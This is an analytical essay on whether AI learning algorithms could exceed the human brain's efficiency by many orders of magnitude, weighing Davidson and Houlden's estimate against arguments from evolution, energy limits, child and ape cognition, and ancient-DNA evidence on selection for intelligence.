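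Gundlach and colleagues provide a little experimental evidence on such overlaps. When they combined improvements, the saving was only about two-thirds, on a logarithmic scale, of what the separate improvements predicted. The same shortfall would reduce the top of Davidson and Houlden's range from 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the 10 they chose. It would also reduce the bottom from 4 to 2.6 and the average from 8.9 to 6.0, but they lowered only the top. The experiment combined a few changes to very small networks, so its result only illustrates what overlap could do to a much longer list of guesses.

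Coordination fits the list least well. Better communication would let a large team of AI systems achieve more, but this isn't the same as learning more with the same computation. *From AGI to ASI* describes the ability that comes closest to a learning gain. Identical copies of a system average the changes that each would make to its parameters, so every copy learns from the experience of all the others. But a thousand copies also do a thousand times as much computation as one, so this saves a great deal of time without necessarily saving any computation. AI companies already train their largest models this way, by dividing the data among many chips.

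Machines already have several of the other advantages. Unlike brains, they can use learning rules that adjust the whole network at once and can reuse the same parameters in different parts of it. They train around the clock, with far more data per parameter than a brain gets. Yet Davidson and Houlden expect the first fully automated AI researcher, ASARA, to need 10,000 times as much computation as a person.

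This is consistent with the estimate, but it implies that machines are much worse than the brain in other respects. If their existing advantages are worth four orders of magnitude and they still end up four behind people, they must be eight orders of magnitude worse in those other respects. That could be true, since nobody knows what the brain's learning algorithm is. But the advantages may also be worth less than the list suggests, in which case machines have less room to improve beyond the brain.

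### Less computation or more ability

Davidson and Houlden interpret their 4 to 10 OOMs as an upward gain, or more ability from the same computation. They think the downward gain, or the same ability from less computation, could be much smaller, because at some point there is too little computation left to do anything useful. For example, nobody will ever train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

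But their largest factor measures a downward gain, which is how much less computation a model would need to reach the same loss. The upward gain is how much better the model could be with the same computation, 6e23 FLOP. The best split of that computation, about 3.3e10 parameters and 3e12 data points, would reduce the total penalty from 1.247 to 0.239. To match that while keeping its present ratio of data to synapses, a brain would need 360 times as many synapses and about 11,000 years of learning. That would take about 130,000 times as much computation, so the upward gain is 5.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

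The direction matters little for this factor, because 5.1 is close to 4.7. This result assumes that the larger brain learns for longer. If the learning period stays at 30 years, the data penalty remains 1.240 however many synapses the brain has. No amount of extra computation would then be enough, and the upward gain would have no finite value. These estimates all rely on a formula that doesn't describe brains well.

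The other factors are a mix of upward and downward gains. Variation between people is naturally an upward gain, since a cleverer brain gets more ability from about the same computation. Relevance is easiest to see as a downward gain, because a student who ignores everything outside one field can master it sooner. Multiplying the factors assumes that an order of magnitude saved is worth the same as an order of magnitude gained, which is doubtful for gains this large.

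### Comparing the estimate with past gains

One objection Davidson and Houlden raise to their own estimate is that nobody has recorded an efficiency gain nearly this large in machine learning. They cite Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years. Davidson later added that, at a fixed level of ability, the team had found no much larger gain that it was confident in.

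Single inventions have also produced much smaller gains than the total needed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer produced about a sevenfold improvement, or 0.8 OOMs. It would take about eight inventions of the same importance to get seven OOMs beyond the brain, in addition to those needed to match the brain.

The reader who corrected the sum replied to this objection that the computation needed to match GPT-2 measures downward gains, which Davidson and Houlden expect to run out sooner than upward gains. Davidson agreed that this weakened the objection. The reply also has some support from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that some methods save more on larger training runs. If that is true in general, tracking how little computation developers need to match an old, small model will understate the gains from new methods. But even Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023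 compute budgets gives only 3.5 OOMs for eleven years of research, half of the seven OOMs in the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range.

Davidson suggested a way to measure upward gains directly. Researchers could use today's methods to train the best model they can with the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then use the scaling trends of that time to estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. He knew of no such data. The method would become less reliable as the gain grew, because researchers would have to extend the old trends further beyond what had been tested.

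The reader also pointed out that other technologies have improved this much. The cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, although he admitted that he had chosen a favourable example. The comparison shows that engineering can produce gains of this size, but not that it can do so without new hardware. Chipmakers built successive generations of factories over those 36 years, whereas a software intelligence explosion is limited to the chips available when it starts.

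Davidson thought the transistor was a great example, but replied that it began far below anything evolution had produced, so its progress is more like a machine catching up with the brain than going beyond it. He suggested comparing energy efficiency instead, since we have both a figure for the brain and a physical limit. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule, somewhat more than current chips. Landauer's limit allows about 3e19, which leaves almost six OOMs above the brain. Energy efficiency is not learning efficiency, and the figure depends on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's rate. But animals have to find food to power their brains, so evolution strongly favored saving energy, and brains still seem to be far from the limit.

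## Judging whether evolution sets a tight bound

Brains use a lot of energy, which is the best reason to expect evolution to have made them efficient. An adult's brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and a newborn's uses 60%, according to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021). Animals that need a lot of food and face few mental challenges, such as bats that hunt in uncluttered places, have smaller brains for their size. An ancestor who could learn the same things with less brain tissue would have needed less food and would probably have left more descendants.

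The reader who called thirteen OOMs implausible applied this kind of reasoning to early childhood. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Brains are costly, so natural selection removes waste from them.
2. Young animals have been learning how objects and bodies behave for many millions of years, so selection has had time to improve that kind of learning.
3. A child does much of the learning that matters in the first years of life. The reader thought that building a model of the world takes at least 10% of the first decade.
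4. Better schooling would only speed up what comes later, so it would save little of the total.

If all four are true, human learning can't be eight OOMs short of the limit.

### How tight the bound would be

Nobody in the exchange put a number on this bound, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that a fraction f of the computation in a person's lifetime learning can't be reduced, and that better methods make the rest s times cheaper. Then:

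Total saving = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

However large s becomes, the total saving can't exceed 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run if they can speed up only part of it. A tenth of the first decade is one year, or 1/30 of the 30 years used to calculate the usual figure of 1e24 FLOP. If f is 1/30, the largest possible saving is a factor of 30.

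| Learning that can't be improved | Share of 30 years | Largest possible saving | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1/6 | 6 times | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 1/15 | 15 times | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1/30 | 30 times | 1.5 |
| 28 hours | 1/10,000 | 10,000 times | 4 |
| 10 seconds | 1/100,000,000 | 100 million times | 8 |

One or two fixed years would therefore limit the saving to between 1.2 and 1.5 OOMs. The opposite view requires much less fixed time, as the bottom rows show. For a saving of eight OOMs, the part of human learning that can't be improved has to fit into ten seconds. Even four OOMs, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, leaves only about 28 hours.

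The third premise matters less than the exchange suggests, because f is a share of computation, not of value. The first two years are a fifteenth of the total whether they teach a tenth of what a person knows or nine-tenths. The reader guessed that he or she saw more of the valuable learning in those years than others did, and Noosphere89 replied that the most valuable periods are from ages 2 to 7 and 13 to 25. The value of the first two years matters only if it is so low that a machine could skip them. An automated AI researcher might not need to learn to walk, but it would probably need some of what a toddler learns about objects, causes and other people.

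The assumption that early learning can't be improved matters much more. The reader said only that evolution had heavily optimised the early years and that they were mostly in equilibrium, which leaves some room for improvement. If better methods could make two years of early learning 100 times more efficient, the limit would rise from 15 times to 1,500 times, or 3.2 OOMs. In general, the limit is 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs plus however many OOMs early learning can improve. A total saving of the full eight OOMs would require early learning to improve by about 6.5 to 6.8 OOMs, which would mean that babies learn extremely inefficiently.

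### Savings and extra ability

The bound applies to downward gains, but it limits upward gains much less. Suppose the first two years still take their full fifteenth of the 1e24 FLOP, but a new method makes the remaining 28 years 100 million times as productive. In those 28 years, the learner does what would otherwise take 2.8 billion years. The two fixed years reduce the overall gain only from 8 OOMs to 7.97.

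This assumes that a more capable adult doesn't need a longer infancy. If 2.8 billion years' worth of study were useful only to someone with a proportionally richer model of the world, infancy, the fixed part, would have to grow in proportion, and the limit of 15 to 30 times would apply to upward gains too. Ordinary experience suggests it doesn't have to, since two years are enough for both future plumbers and future mathematicians. But no one has gone far enough beyond the human range to test this.

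Davidson and Houlden interpret their range as an upward gain, so the reader's argument doesn't refute the range as they meant it. But the argument does rule out combining their figure with premises like the reader's to conclude that a machine could learn what an adult knows in the equivalent of ten seconds.

Machines can also avoid repeating early learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what a generation of animals learns is lost when that generation dies, leaving only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Books and teaching preserve some of what people learn, but every child still has to work out how to see and grasp. A developer can train a model of the world once and start later models from copies of it. Copying doesn't reduce the training the original model needs, so the bound still holds for a learner that starts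 from nothing. But a company that improves its AI systems over many generations may need to do the fixed part of the training only once.

A co-author of the original paper replied that the reader's argument didn't address undertraining, the claim that the brain has far too many synapses for the amount of data it receives. The two years of experience a baby needs don't determine how much computation each second of experience requires. A brain with 1e14 synapses does about 1e15 FLOP/s whether or not a smaller network could learn the same things. The comparison with language models in the previous section suggested that a better balance between synapses and data might save one or two OOMs. If that saving also applied to the early years, the limit on the total would rise to between 2.2 and 3.5 OOMs, which is much looser but still well below eight.

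Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has argued that the brain is close to optimal, gives a reason to doubt that it is larger than it needs to be. He estimates that a person's senses deliver about a million bits per second after compression, or 1e15 bits in a billion seconds. He also estimates that the brain's 2e14 synapses store about 5 bits each, for a total of 1e15 bits. He thinks the match is probably not a coincidence, because a learner needs enough memory to store its own history. However, a network large enough to store a lifetime of experience isn't necessarily the smallest one that could learn from it.

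### Toddlers and chimpanzees

The reader cited *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to support the premise that early learning evolved long ago. In it, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to culture rather than raw intelligence, partly because young children and apes perform about equally well on many mental tests. If toddlers learn much the same things as young chimpanzees, the ability to learn them probably goes back at least to our last common ancestor, more than six million years ago.

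The main evidence comes from Herrmann and colleagues (2007). They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a working tool. The other six tested social skills, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%.

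Critics have mostly attacked the social half of the study. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the testers were human, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes didn't. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins later argued that studies of this kind don't separate the effects of species and upbringing, because they compare children raised in families with apes raised in institutions. If they are right, the apes could have done better under fairer conditions, so the gap in social skills is smaller than the scores suggest, and chimpanzees may even be ahead of toddlers on the physical tasks. The criticism doesn't count against the idea that toddlers' abilities are evolutionarily old.

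Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old and averaged about ten, roughly four times the children's age. Henrich answers that older apes do no better on these tests than younger ones, whereas children keep improving for years.

Memory provides a second line of evidence. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) trained chimpanzees at Kyoto University to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to remember which was where. Ayumu, the best of the three young chimpanzees, got about 80% of the trials right even when the numerals were visible for only 0.21 seconds, while university students fell to about 40%.

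Noosphere89 objected that this kind of research compares carefully selected chimpanzees with fairly average people. This is a good objection to the memory study, because Ayumu was the top performer in a very small group and had practised far more than the students. Two people matched him when Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let them practise. However, the objection doesn't apply to Herrmann and colleagues, who tested more than a hundred chimpanzees at African sanctuaries without picking out the cleverest. So we should set the memory result aside, but the similarity on physical tasks is fairly good evidence that the underlying abilities are old.

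But an old ability isn't necessarily optimal, and the comparison gives a small reason to think that toddlers aren't at the limit. If Henrich is right that a chimpanzee performs about as well at three as it ever will, it gets there in about the same time as a child, with a brain roughly a third of the size. If a brain's computation is proportional to its size, the young chimpanzee used less than half as much as the toddler to reach the same score. This isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because the toddler also learned other things, including the beginnings of a language. But equal scores don't show that either learner got there with as little computation as possible.

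The tests support the reader's argument in one respect. They suggest that the gap between people and apes grows mainly after the age of two or three, which fits the concession that learning at ten is far from equilibrium. But tests on apes can't show whether selection has brought any stage of human learning to equilibrium, which would take evidence from genetics.

### What an optimum would be an optimum of

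Even if evolution had perfected the way babies learn, we would need to know what it had perfected learning for, and which designs had been available to it, before drawing a conclusion about machines. Bostrom and colleagues offer a test that helps with both questions. It refines an idea that Bostrom and Sandberg introduced in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) to judge drugs and genetic changes that promise to improve healthy people. They ask of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

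One reason to doubt that the bound is tight is that the trade-offs have changed. Our ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that needed more energy raised their risk of starving. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, and a longer period of growth after birth was dangerous. Selection could therefore have stopped favouring larger brains before learning stopped improving. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability, which suggests that extra size would still have helped. Data centres don't face the limit that birth set on brain size, and they can get energy far more easily than hunter-gatherers could get food.

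Another answer is that we want something evolution didn't select for. Selection favoured people who left more descendants. Mathematics and writing are so recent that selection had little chance to favour people who were good at them in particular, and Bostrom and colleagues think fairly small changes to the brain might improve both greatly. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how quickly AI will improve, similarly argues that evolution selected for immediate reproductive success, which culture doesn't always serve, while developers select AI systems for being useful. The commenter thinks this difference matters more than whether people are better at optimising than evolution.

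The last kind of answer is that evolution was unable to produce the improvement. No animal could grow a silicon chip, however useful one might be. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a large change would make them better. The human appendix may be an example. It can become fatally infected, but a smaller appendix is infected more often, so selection may be unable to eliminate it by gradually shrinking it. Evolution may also not have had enough time.

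Bostrom and colleagues don't discuss AI training, but their test can sort the seven gains in Davidson and Houlden's estimate by how surprising it is that people don't have them already.

| Claimed gain | Why evolution might not have produced it | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Animals don't live long enough, and a longer childhood delays reproduction | Good |
| Relevance of data | A specialist in AI research would have had no advantage in the past | Good |
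| Quality of data | Textbooks and expert teaching are very recent | Good |
| Physical constraints | Cells can't send signals as fast as chips | Good, if biology had no other route to the same result |
| Coordination | Brains can't copy their internal states to one another | Good |
| Variation between people | Better gene variants may have side effects or may not have spread yet | Uncertain |
| Learning algorithm | Blind search may have got stuck on an inferior design | Weak without an example |

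Davidson and Houlden illustrate evolution's limitations in designing the learning algorithm with a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The nerve shows that evolution can leave a wasteful design in place for a very long time. But a few metres of unnecessary nerve do a giraffe little harm, whereas a wasteful way of learning would make an animal need more food every day. The giraffe is therefore weak evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is wasteful.

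If we grant the critics both doubtful rows and count no gain from better algorithms or human variation, Davidson and Houlden's range falls from 4–14 OOMs to 3–11.5. If we also count the gain from more data as tenfold, as the evidence on human data efficiency suggests, the range is 3–7.5. These figures rest on the same guesswork as the original ranges and ignore overlaps. Still, they show that the argument from evolution is strongest against a fairly small part of the estimate. Most of the estimate depends on advantages that evolution couldn't have given us or that there was little selection pressure for.

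### Constraints that machines escape and constraints they acquire

Bostrom and colleagues add a warning that applies to the row on physical constraints. Even if evolution couldn't use our method, we still need to explain why it didn't reach the same result in some other way, if it could have.

Weight sharing is an example. An artificial network can use the same connection strengths to look for an edge in every part of an image, so what it learns about one part applies everywhere. A brain can't do this directly, because each synapse is a physical object in one place. But people move their eyes, which brings different parts of a scene to the same patch of retina and the same circuits behind it. This gives the brain some of the benefit of weight sharing, so machines may gain less from escaping the constraint than it seems.

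The slowness of nerve signals is harder to work around. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second, while chips run at about a billion cycles per second. A person takes between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise an object. If each processing step takes about ten milliseconds, the brain has time for only ten to a hundred steps in a row. It can do an enormous number of things at each step, but it can't use a method that needs a thousand steps in a row, even if that method would involve far less work overall.

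One of Cannell's critics illustrates the effect of time pressure with the sine function. A chip that must produce the answer within two clock cycles has to store a huge table of answers. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer from a short formula and needs almost no table. A brain under similar time pressure may use a lot of synapses to store what a faster machine would work out. Nobody knows how much of the brain's computation goes to this. Cannell replies that methods with many steps usually save only a little work, and that moving data to and from memory can cancel out the saving.

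Brains also seem to change each synapse using only nearby signals. Artificial networks use gradient descent, which calculates how every connection contributed to an error and adjusts all of them together. Gradient descent is an advantage only if the brain has no good local substitute for it, and neuroscientists don't yet know what learning rule the brain uses. Machines are also less limited by power, since a developer can buy megawatts, while a person's brain has to run on about 20 watts and stay cool inside a skull.

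Machines also face new constraints. Davidson and Houlden mention two, access to memory and the inability to develop hardware and software together. In the brain, a synapse both stores a connection strength and does the calculation that uses it. A conventional chip keeps most of its numbers in separate memory and has to fetch them. Cannell calculates that reading a brain's worth of connection strengths once from memory three centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power a brain uses.

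Chips avoid most of that fetching by using each number many times once they have it, for example by processing thousands of training examples together. This favours learning methods that work on large batches. A method that learned as people do, by changing a little after each new experience, would have to fetch the whole network each time. Some of the brain's better methods might therefore run badly on existing chips, which matters for a software intelligence explosion because in that scenario the hardware stays fixed.

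Memory also limits a network's size. Cannell estimates that a network as large as the brain would have needed about a thousand graphics chips from 2021 just to fit in memory. Those chips could have run about a thousand copies at roughly human speed, but they couldn't have run one copy a thousand times as fast.

The brain's hardware and its way of learning also evolved together, so they suit each other. During a software explosion, AI researchers would have to fit their methods to chips designed for today's networks. Davidson and Houlden allow for these drawbacks in their estimate that escaping the brain's constraints would bring a net gain of 3 to 100 times. They say it is hard to know how large the gain will be, and a net gain of zero seems possible on existing hardware.

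### Energy limits and learning limits

The strongest case that evolution has reached a physical limit is about energy efficiency. Forethought's figures put the brain almost six orders of magnitude below the physical ceiling, while Cannell thinks it is within about one order of magnitude of any practical limit for its size. They disagree mainly about how many tiny physical events it takes to multiply two numbers.

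Forethought starts from Landauer's limit and assumes that multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which takes about 3e-20 joules. Cannell, writing earlier, points out that a switch running at the Landauer minimum gives the wrong answer half the time, so he allows more energy for each event, about 1.6e-20 joules at the brain's voltage. More importantly, he thinks a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles to represent a result with 8-bit precision, because fewer would be too noisy. His minimum is therefore about 1e-15 joules per operation, more than 30,000 times Forethought's.

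If the brain does 1e14 to 1e15 such operations per second, its synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt by this calculation. Cannell adds up to 1 watt for sending signals along the brain's billion metres of wiring. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts in total, and some of that keeps its cells alive. On these assumptions, evolution has left little energy to save.

Cannell's physics is in dispute. One commenter argued that the energy used to represent a bit doesn't have to be lost as heat, so a computer could be both reliable and close to Landauer's limit. Another doubted his rule for the energy that wires use, and a third compared it with ordinary network cables. A cable that carries ten billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end, uses about 20 to 50 times less energy per bit and unit of distance than Cannell's figure for reliable signals. This shows that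 his minimum isn't a law of physics for every kind of wire. It doesn't settle the dispute, because his figure is for wires a few nanometres across and network cables are too big to fit in a skull.

But even if Cannell is completely right, his result would mostly limit how much better chips can become, which Forethought counts separately from software. Only about two of Forethought's six OOMs for chips are possible with the current type of technology, and Cannell likewise puts graphics chips one or two OOMs from their practical limits. The software estimate concerns how many operations a learner needs, regardless of how much energy each one uses. A brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still do a million times more operations than necessary.

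Several of Cannell's critics made versions of this point. One argued that the brain may be the best possible machine by output per joule but a poor one by some other measure. Birds fly efficiently on the food they eat, but aeroplanes cross an ocean faster on cheap fuel. Another observed that the electricity to run an AI agent might cost about $2,000 a year, a tiny fraction of a researcher's salary. If energy isn't what limits AI, we can learn little about how far AI can go from evolution's success at saving energy.

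Cannell does offer separate evidence about the brain's methods. He notes that the visual system recognises objects in very few steps, so it can't be taking many unnecessary ones, and that artificial networks trained on natural images develop early layers resembling the brain's first visual area. If evolution and engineers arrived at the same design by different routes, that design may be close to the best.

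This is real evidence about vision, but it doesn't establish a limit for learning in general. A computation with few sequential steps can still do a lot of unnecessary work within each step. Brains and artificial networks are also similar partly by design, since engineers modelled some of the earliest learned vision systems on that same visual area. One critic thought the similarity was weak evidence that no third method could be far better than both. Cannell disagreed, but he acknowledges that strong claims about the efficiency of the brain's circuits are hard to make.

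He also limits his claim in two ways. First, he thinks that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about a thousand graphics chips could train a brain-sized model in roughly a month for about $1 million. He therefore expects software to improve a great deal before it matches the brain, and doubts only that it can go far beyond that. Second, he claims only that the brain is efficient at tasks that mattered during evolution, such as seeing. He accepts that it is probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the methods that people learn for themselves, such as how to develop a theory in physics or design an algorithm. Those methods are much of what an AI researcher spends twenty years learning, and are what an automated researcher would most need.

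## Judging whether human intelligence is at an evolutionary equilibrium

Noosphere89 argued against the tight bound on the grounds that humans are not at an evolutionary equilibrium. If evolution is still improving the human brain, the brain can't be the best learner evolution could produce. Noosphere89 therefore considered thirteen orders of magnitude still plausible, though very uncertain.

For the reasoning, Noosphere89 linked to a comment from a discussion of whether gene editing could produce much cleverer children. A sceptic had argued that intelligence has been under strong selection for millions of years, so evolution should already have found the easy improvements. The reply in the linked comment was that human intelligence had been rising quickly by evolutionary standards until recently, so many helpful gene variants should still be spreading because selection hasn't had time to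 finish. That argument concerned variants that some people already carry. A gain of 50 IQ points would have been plenty to support it, whereas the dispute over thirteen orders of magnitude is about a much larger gain.

### Why civilisation began when it did

The commenter gave two reasons for thinking that intelligence was still rising. The first was that brains grew steadily throughout human evolution, which anyone can check by measuring old skulls. The second was that people went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years, which is very fast compared with evolution. If intelligence had already stopped rising by then, it would have had to stop at almost exactly the level civilisation requires, which would be a strange coincidence. It is more likely that civilisation began soon after people became clever enough for it, which would make us about the least intelligent animal that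 could have built one.

Another participant objected that at least ten separate populations invented farming within a few thousand years of one another. They can't all have become smarter at once. The end of the last ice age is a better explanation, because it gave many regions a stable growing season at roughly the same time. People had also lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 years or more before anyone farmed there.

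The commenter agreed that the climate triggered farming, but pointed out that the ice age began only about 115,000 years ago, while anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The commenter asked why these humans didn't start farming before the ice age if they already had our intelligence.

Genes are not the only possible explanation for the rise of farming. Farming also takes tools, knowledge of plants and enough people to pass that knowledge on, and all of these can build up slowly while genes stay the same. Even if the commenter is right, the argument shows only that intelligence was still rising at some point in the last 100,000 years or so. It doesn't show how much further intelligence could have risen.

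### How selection uses up variation

A genetic variant that helps its carriers leave more descendants becomes more common until everyone has it. Selection then has no differences between people to act on for that variant. If this had happened to every useful variant, no further improvement could come from the existing gene pool.

The speed depends on the selection coefficient, s, which is the variant's proportional advantage per generation. If p is the share of gene copies that are of the useful kind, the odds p/(1 − p) grow as follows over t generations:

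New odds = old odds × e^(s × t)

People who inherit one variant of the CCR5 gene from both parents are completely resistant to HIV. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, estimate that the variant had an advantage of 1.2% per generation between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. HIV didn't yet infect people, so the variant must have helped in some other way, perhaps against plague. It started at a frequency of about 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Over 4,000 years, or about 140 generations, the odds should have grown by a factor of e^1.7, or 5.4. That gives odds of about 1 to 9, or 10%, close to the 8% the team found in ancient DNA. At the same rate, the variant would have needed another 16,000 years to reach 99%.

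Variants that affect intelligence spread much more slowly, because each has such a small effect. Each edit in the gene-editing proposal was expected to add about 0.1 IQ points. Suppose that people with IQs 15 points higher raise 1% more children (an invented figure). A variant worth 0.1 points then has an advantage of about 0.007%, and would take about 3.5 million years to go from 2% to 99% of the population's gene copies, half the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

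Chance also matters for variants this weak. Some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, so the frequency of every variant changes slightly at random each generation, which geneticists call drift. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift outweighs selection for advantages below roughly 0.005%. A slightly useful variant can easily disappear, and a slightly harmful one can spread to everyone. Even with unlimited time, selection wouldn't perfect a trait that depends on thousands of such variants.

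However, the average of a trait can change much faster than any one variant spreads. If thousands of variants each become slightly more common, their small effects add up. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical prediction that when conditions change and a new level of a trait becomes best, the average reaches that level in about 100 generations, or 3,000 years. Selection then takes another 10,000 to 100,000 generations to remove the remaining variation.

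Genetic differences in intelligence between people are weak evidence that the average is still rising, because a population whose average stopped changing long ago could have differences just as large. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, a study of mutations and cognitive ability, cites twin, family and adoption studies that put the heritability of general intelligence in adults at 50–80%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on Gwern's website, estimates that common variants alone account for more than 33% of the differences in test scores, or 44% with better tests.

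### What ancient DNA shows

A more direct test is whether the genetic variants associated with higher test scores have become more common. When commenters debated this in early 2025, one cited a study of ancient DNA that was then available only as a preprint. That preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), analysed 8,433 people from Europe and the Near East. The version published in 2026 covers 15,836 ancient people over 18,000 years and 6,438 modern ones.

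The team used polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people alive today. The average score for intelligence rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. Nearly all of the increase happened before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend was close to zero.

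Polygenic scores can easily suggest selection that never happened. Suppose that one group of people is taller because it eats better. Any variant that happens to be common in that group will then seem to make people tall, even if it does nothing. If the group's ancestors later moved into a region, the region's average score would rise without any selection. In Akbari and colleagues' study, the score for height showed an overwhelming trend before they corrected for ancestry and no significant trend afterward.

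They therefore checked the schooling result in two further ways. First, they recalculated the scores with effects measured in East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, and the trend remained. Then they used studies of families, which avoid the problem because which of a parent's variants a child inherits is random. The trend remained again, but the evidence was much weaker because these studies are small. Together, the checks make it unlikely that migration explains the whole trend.

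It is less clear what selection was acting on. For most of the period, nobody took intelligence tests or went to school. The variants associated with more schooling also tend to be associated with a lower risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured some of them for reasons unrelated to thinking. The team also separated the part of schooling that reflects cognitive ability from the part that reflects other qualities, such as persistence. Both had risen, and the difference between them was not significant.

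The published estimate doesn't support a rise in average IQ from about 70 to about 100, which is how one participant in the gene-editing discussion had read the preprint's graph. If one standard deviation of the score equaled one of IQ, the estimated rise of 0.74 standard deviations would be 11 points. But the score includes only some of the relevant variants, so these would account for less than 11 points, and the other variants may have changed too. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 11, and it describes genes rather than how well people in the past could think.

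The results support the claim that the population was out of equilibrium between 10,000 and 2,000 years ago, but they give much less support to the claim that it still is. We would expect a rise followed by a flat period if farming changed the optimal level of some trait and the average then reached it. The rise might also have stopped because selection weakened or other pressures began to cancel its effect. In Iceland, selection has even reversed over the past century, and people with lower scores for schooling have had more children.

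### Brains, farms and schools

The evidence from skulls is also inconclusive. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so selection must have favoured bigger brains for a long time, but that growth seems to have ended long ago. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the same data in 2022 and found no shrinkage at any time since our species appeared. Neither study found recent growth. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic score for brain volume, even though larger brains and longer schooling share some of their genetic causes.

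If brain size stopped changing, it may have reached a limit set by food or by the width of the birth canal. The brain could still have become better at learning after that, because the same volume can hold a different arrangement of cells. A stable brain size is therefore only weak evidence that learning ability has reached an equilibrium.

The strongest evidence that human intelligence is not at equilibrium is how recently people started to learn as they do now. Farming is about 430 generations old and writing about 180. Most people could not read until the last two centuries, a span of about seven generations. In that time, a variant with the 1.2% advantage estimated for CCR5 would rise in frequency only from 8% to 8.6%. Evolution can't have adapted the brain to school so quickly, even if good pupils always had more children.

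However, the defender of the tight bound had already conceded what this supports, that learning at around age ten is far from equilibrium. The genetic evidence is also about adults' test scores and years of schooling, and doesn't show whether the way babies learn has reached equilibrium. The defender put much of the valuable learning before the age of two and Noosphere89 put it later, but neither offered any measurements. If the defender was right, the evidence doesn't cover the most important period, while if Noosphere89 was right, a good deal of the valuable learning happens at ages when disequilibrium is likely.

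### Harmful mutations at equilibrium

Differences in intelligence could also persist because new mutations keep arising. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations, says that each person has around 70 new mutations, which are far more likely to be harmful or neutral than helpful. Half of all human genes play some part in the nervous system, which means that many mutations affect the brain. Selection removes the harmful ones gradually, while new ones replace them. The population is in mutation-selection balance when selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise.

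For a harmful variant that costs its carriers a fraction s of their descendants, and that arises by mutation at a rate u, the balance is at a frequency of about:

p = u/s

Suppose 10,000 genes affect the brain, each copy of a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful mutation per generation, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of descendants by 1%. The harmful versions of each gene will then stay at a frequency of 0.1%. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person carries about 20 harmful mutations. Some people carry 12 and others 28, and they will differ in ability even though the population as a whole isn't changing.

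*The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* attributes this explanation of differences in intelligence to Penke and colleagues. According to *Evolutionary and differential psychology*, it fits intelligence better than personality because higher ability seems to have very few drawbacks. If higher intelligence is almost always useful, there must be some reason why not everyone has it, and a constant supply of harmful mutations would be one.

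The evidence for this theory is mixed. If harmful mutations were the main cause of differences in intelligence, people with more rare mutations should do worse on tests. The study of rare variants mentioned above counted the mutations that change the proteins a person's genes produce, and found that the total was not associated with cognitive ability in childhood or old age. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, although most of the genome doesn't code for proteins and many of the mutations counted may have been harmless. But *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality* reports genetic effects on intelligence that standard tests of common variants can't detect, and rare mutations may be among them. Common variants still account for a large share of the differences, and one participant in the gene-editing discussion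 doubted that harmful mutations are the main source of them.

Selection can also maintain variation by favouring different variants in different places or periods, or by favouring people who inherit two different versions of a gene. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a population in Paraguay, lists both among possible explanations for personality differences. These explanations and mutation-selection balance could all be partly true.

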